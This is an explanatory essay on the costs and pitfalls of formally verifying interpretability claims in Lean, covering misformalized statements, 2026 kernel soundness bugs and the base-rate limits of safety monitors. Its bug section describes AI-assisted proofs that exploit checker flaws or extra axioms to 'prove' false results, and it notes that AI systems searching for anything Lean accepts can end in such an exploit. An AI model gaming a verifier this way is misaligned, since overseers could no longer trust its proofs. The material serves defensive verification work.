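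An existing library can make a formal proof much shorter. Garg's formalization of Gale and Shapley's paper on stable matching has 388 lines of its own, because most of what it needs is in his shared library. Formalizing his paper on surge pricing took 142,948 lines. Interpretability researchers have no comparable library of results about circuits or features, so the first proofs would be long.

A long proof takes computing time, but nobody has to read it. In *ProofVMM*, a method for auditing Lean proofs, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) explain that a reviewer only has to check the final statement and the definitions it depends on. A strange intermediate lemma does no harm if Lean accepts the whole proof. For example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17.4 million lines, but reviewers mainly confirmed that its statement matches the definition already in Lean's mathematical library,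 and then ran independent proof checkers.

That procedure needs a trusted definition to compare with. Lean's library has one for the Riemann hypothesis, but interpretability has no agreed definition of "feature" or "faithful circuit". A reviewer of an interpretability claim would therefore have to judge the definitions, which is likely to take longer than checking the statement built from them.

### How often formal statements are wrong

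Even careful people often misformalize statements. After Browning and colleagues had written and manually reviewed their 50 statements, AI audits found that the team had made mistakes in 11 of them. The team fixed these before release, and nobody had found more by October 2026. FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems stated in Lean, contained 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes by 2 October 2026. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, though some statements may have needed more than one, and others may still be wrong.

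The label "proved" can also mislead even when Lean has accepted everything. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten formalization projects on faster integer multiplication. Five had the status "Proved", but only three established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers. A single auditor made these judgements. In a separate session, an AI agent proved 21 theorems for one of the unfinished projects, but none helped close its open goal, and two were for the wrong data layout.

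AI reviewers can pass inadequate formalizations and miss good ones. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as fully formalized were weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the statements that really were formalized.

Some faults turn up again and again, and each has an obvious counterpart in interpretability.

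A formal statement can be weaker than the intended claim because its quantifiers are in the wrong order. One of She and Wang's test papers states that a single constant C satisfies p(1 − p)/n ≤ C/n for every n. If a draft allowed a different C for each n, the proof would be trivial and the result almost empty, since any bounded quantity would satisfy the bound. A claim that a small circuit accounts for a behaviour can be weakened in the same way, by allowing a different circuit for each prompt.

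**Nothing satisfies the theorem's conditions.** A reviewing agent in She and Wang's kit rejected a draft because one of its assumed inputs was false, which would have made the theorem empty. Suppose a theorem about an SAE with 24,576 nonzero dictionary vectors in 768 dimensions assumes that all of them are perpendicular to each other. No such dictionary exists, so one can prove any conclusion about it.

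One subtle error Garg has seen is Lean code that assumes a fact it was supposed to prove. A theorem that "every circuit is faithful" would have this error if its definition of a circuit already required faithfulness.

Lean defines a/0 as 0 instead of raising an error. Suppose the relative error of a circuit C on an input x is |M(C, x) − M(N, x)| / |M(N, x)|, where M is the logit difference and N is the full model. If M(N, x) is exactly 0, the relative error in Lean is also 0, so the circuit counts as perfect on that input however wrong it is.

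**The formal statement may cover only part of the claim.** She and Wang gave a model one of their papers without their kit. The model's output listed two theorems as proved, but its Lean files covered only the case p < q.

Testing a statement on small cases catches many of these faults. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to try proving or refuting special cases, reasoning that a surprisingly easy proof suggests the statement is wrong. She and Wang's kit also records a digital fingerprint of each statement once a reviewer approves it, so that the agent writing the proof can't change it unnoticed.

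### Bugs in Lean

Lean's guarantee depends on its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept a proof of "False". In principle, such a proof voids the guarantee, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

The first came on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

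The next one did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of his report, in a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda, an independent checker, didn't have this bug. But it had a different one, and a malicious proof could have exploited both at once.

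In September, the developers fixed three more problems that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one was in how Lean manages memory. One of the resulting false proofs also passed nanoda's check. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that all three problems occur only with deliberately constructed input and don't matter to people who check only their own code.

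Trail of Bits, a security company, found another kind of problem while using GPT-5.6. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for cutting a piece out of a text at an enormous position. The company used this mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof relied on an extra axiom that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code, not on a kernel bug, and anyone who printed the theorem's list of axioms would have seen the extra one.

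These bugs give little reason to doubt theorems that people formalized in good faith, because a proof is unlikely to exploit such a flaw by accident. A proof that several independent kernels accept is safer still. The bugs do matter for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI systems that search hard for anything Lean accepts. The Collatz case shows that such a search can end in an exploit. A company that receives an AI-written proof about a model's safety should therefore check which axioms the proof uses and run it through more than one up-to-date checker.

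For most claims, though, a wrong formal statement is a larger risk than a kernel bug. Developers quickly fixed the few known kernel bugs of 2026, but there are hundreds of known misformalizations, and even a perfect kernel would accept proofs of them.

### What interpretability claims would cost

Nobody has published figures for how much effort formal interpretability takes. The following table estimates it from one theorem project, a handful of small verified networks, and the effort formalization has taken in mathematics.

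| Kind of claim | Writing the statement | Proving or computing it | Checking the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem about an architecture | Days to weeks | Hours of AI work, perhaps $10 to $1,300 | Hours to days for someone who knows Lean and transformers |
| One small network | Days | Seconds to hours of computing, but weeks or months if the proof needs a new explanation | About a day |
| A large model on a finite list of inputs | Days | Minutes to days on a graphics processor | Days, mostly spent on definitions |
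| A large model on all inputs | Nobody knows how to write most of these claims | Out of reach at any price | Unknown |

The first row is the most reliable because theorems about architectures resemble ordinary mathematics. The dollar range assumes these theorems are about as hard as the results that She and Wang or Garg checked. Discovering a new theorem could cost much more than checking a known one.

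Computing time is rarely the obstacle for one small network. Certifying circuits in image classifiers took minutes, and the compact proofs also needed little computing. Most of the work in the compact proofs was finding an explanation good enough to shorten the proof. AI agents might greatly reduce that work, since a program can score each attempt by its bound and length. Requiring Lean to reproduce the network's rounding exactly would add a lot of computing time, because TorchLean's bit-by-bit arithmetic is slow.

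The third row is cheaper than one might expect. Take the indirect object circuit and a set of 59 million template sentences. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and running it takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. At 16 tokens a sentence, a full run takes about

59,000,000 × 16 × 248,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A modern data-centre processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 40 minutes. Running the ablated model as well would double the time. So for a few dollars, one could replace the sampled average for this circuit with the exact average for the whole set, and find the worst sentence. This would settle the claim for the network as it runs on that machine, without a proof in Lean.

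Making proofs easier to write wouldn't help much with a claim about all inputs, because someone must first find a certificate for Lean to check. For networks with ReLU neurons, a verifier must consider both states of every neuron that could be on or off in the input region. Fifty such neurons can give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Verifiers avoid most of these by using looser bounds, but the looseness builds up from layer to layer. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons at each token position, and its attention layers also multiply unknown quantities together. Current models are far larger. Worst-case claims about circuits are probably false for some strange input, in which case even a better solver couldn't prove them.

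The other obstacle is missing definitions. Browning and colleagues say that many of the 157 remaining *Annals* theorems are close to impossible to state in Lean at present, because its library lacks concepts from fields such as symplectic geometry. Mathematicians have already defined those concepts on paper, so formalizing them is slow work with a clear target. But to formalize the claim "this model never represents an intention to deceive the user", someone would have to define what it means to represent something, which internal states count as an intention, and which outputs are deceptive. An AI system could quickly write many candidate definitions, but people would still have to decide whether any of them was right.

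### Is a proof worth the price?

Many interpretability researchers would answer no, at least for large models. Tests can show that a tool helps people catch bad behaviour even if no one has a theorem about why it works. Anthropic's interpretability team moved in this direction in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey explained in "Interpretability team priorities update" that it was shifting from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming practical, and Anthropic was already running monitors that build on them.

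Testing a monitor instead of formalizing the claims behind it seems a reasonable use of a team's time. A monitor that reads a model's activations needs to raise an alarm at the right times, and the team can measure that on cases that weren't used to build it. The monitor can work without a unique dictionary or a minimal circuit. Formal work also takes time from the few people who understand both the models and the mathematics. If they formalize the wrong definition of a feature, the result may look more certain than the original claim without being any more useful.

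The argument for proof is that it can cover inputs that tests miss. Developers mostly worry about inputs they haven't seen, and an attacker will look for the ones the tests missed. A certified bound can rule out failures for every input in the set it covers, which a good average on past cases can't do. But an attacker can choose an input outside that set, and for large models the sets that anyone can certify are still tiny.

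However, both sides need exact statements, even if only one wants proofs. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set where half of the outputs are harmful, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one output in 100,000 is harmful, a million outputs contain 10 harmful ones. The monitor catches 9 or 10 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. Whether "the monitor's alarms are reliable" is true depends on the mix of outputs it monitors, so the claim has to specify that mix.

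Lindsey says that Anthropic's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. To decide when they are, someone will have to specify the inputs, the acceptable rate of misses and the conditions under which the measured rate should still hold. The case for also proving the claim is strongest when a network is small, a failure would be serious and the possible inputs are easy to describe. It is weakest for a monitor that its developers plan to replace in a few months.

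### Stating a claim without proving it

Writing the exact statement without proving it takes less work. In Lean, an author can put the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean then checks that the statement is well formed and marks the theorem as unproved. Browning and colleagues released all 50 of their theorems in this form.

Their results suggest that this step alone exposes a good share of hidden assumptions. The audits that found missing conditions in seven *Annals* papers compared statements with papers, without needing to formalize the original proofs. But an audit of statements would miss many errors in reasoning. Of the 13 faulty results that She and Wang's agents found, six had a failed argument, which people usually find only by following the proof.

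Most experimental interpretability papers contain few proofs, so less would be lost by formalizing only the statement. For a circuit, the statement could be a short program, not necessarily in Lean, that takes the weights, generates the inputs, performs the ablation and returns true or false. To write it, researchers would have to specify everything that the usual wording of a circuit claim leaves open, from the mix of inputs to the largest gap allowed. They could then test the program on a toy network where they know the right answer, such as the one that outputs a + b, and include an input where the metric is zero. For people who have just run the experiments, this would probably take a day or two, since most of the code already exists.

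The exact statement may be less impressive than the sentence in the paper's abstract, and some authors will dislike that. The exact statement could also be wrong in any of the ways described above, so someone other than its author should read it. But other researchers could run the check on inputs the authors didn't try, and an AI system could look for a counterexample or a proof without having to guess what the authors meant.
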